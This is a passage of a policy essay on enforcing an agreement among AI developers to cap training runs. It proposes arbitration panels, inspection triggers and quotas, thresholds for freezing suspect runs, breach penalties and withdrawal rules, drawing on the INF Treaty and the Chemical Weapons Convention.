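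### Who rules on a suspected breach?

The INF Treaty had no judge, and the two governments discussed complaints in a joint commission, where either could disagree. In 2014, thirteen years after inspections had ended, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and Russia denied it. In January 2019 Russia put the missile on display. The United States refused to attend because a display would not show how far the missile could fly, and it left the treaty that August. AI developers could not wait five years to settle a dispute, so their agreement would need someone with the power to rule on it.

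An auditor can establish that a job used 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, but a panel should decide whether a run that continues an older model counts as new under the agreement. Companies already resolve contract disputes this way, with each side naming an arbitrator and those two choosing a third, who in this case should understand training. The panel could work fast enough, since under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules an emergency arbitrator normally decides within 15 days of receiving the file.

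The agreement should list the events that start an investigation, so that nobody has to decide under pressure whether to accuse a competitor. These events might include a job above half the limit, a report from an employee, or a week when records arrive late. Late records have to count because otherwise a cheater would stop sending them.

Each developer should also be entitled to demand an inspection without first proving anything. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right, but none used it in the first 25 years, even though members accused each other of violations. Demanding an inspection is an accusation, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the country that asked. The INF Treaty avoided this by giving each side a fixed number of short-notice visits, 20 a year at first, which both used routinely. Each developer could demand two inspections a year, and the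 auditor could add random ones so that nobody could tell whether a visit had been demanded.

The strength of evidence the parties need depends on how they would respond to it. Acting makes sense when the chance of cheating is above a/(a + b), where a is the harm from acting against an honest firm and b is the harm from letting a cheat continue. Suppose freezing a suspected run for a few days would do 1 unit of harm to an honest firm, while letting a forbidden run continue would do 10 to the others. The parties should then freeze the run if the chance of cheating is above 9 percent, so a single flag, which puts it at 30 percent, is enough. Ending the agreement by mistake might do 20 units of harm, while keeping a cheat in it might do only 5 if the run is already frozen. The parties should then end it only if the chance is above 80 percent. Two independent flags put it at 77 percent, which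 is slightly too low.

For a suspected training run, the steps could be:

1. The auditor asks for the records, and the developer has two days to hand them over.
2. The developer saves the half-trained model and freezes the run. Its chips may do other permitted work.
3. Within a week the auditor reports whether the run broke the limit. If not, the developer resumes, and whoever wrongly called for the inspection pays for the lost time.
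4. If the facts are clear but their meaning is not, the panel rules within two weeks.
5. A developer in breach deletes the model under the auditor's supervision and loses its deposit. The others may do an equally large run, or leave if it happens again.

A two-week wait for a ruling is tolerable even when the cheater has 200,000 chips, because the freeze stops its run in the meantime. Deletion is a limited remedy because the developer keeps what its engineers learned, and an auditor can't easily prove that no copy remains.

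Finally, the developers need a way to withdraw. The INF Treaty required six months' notice, which is far longer than rivals would need to restart their work. The auditor should stay until the notice expires, since a developer that has announced its departure has the most reason to start early. A fixed end date also tempts developers to start early, but one that starts a run three days early gains only three days.

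Developers will also want to leave if a company outside the agreement overtakes them. A perplexity limit would make this condition unusually easy to check for open models, because anyone can download the weights and run the agreed test. If an outsider published a model beyond the limit, every member would get the same result and could leave without accusing anyone. If the outsider kept its model closed or used it only in-house, members would have to guess from public traces.
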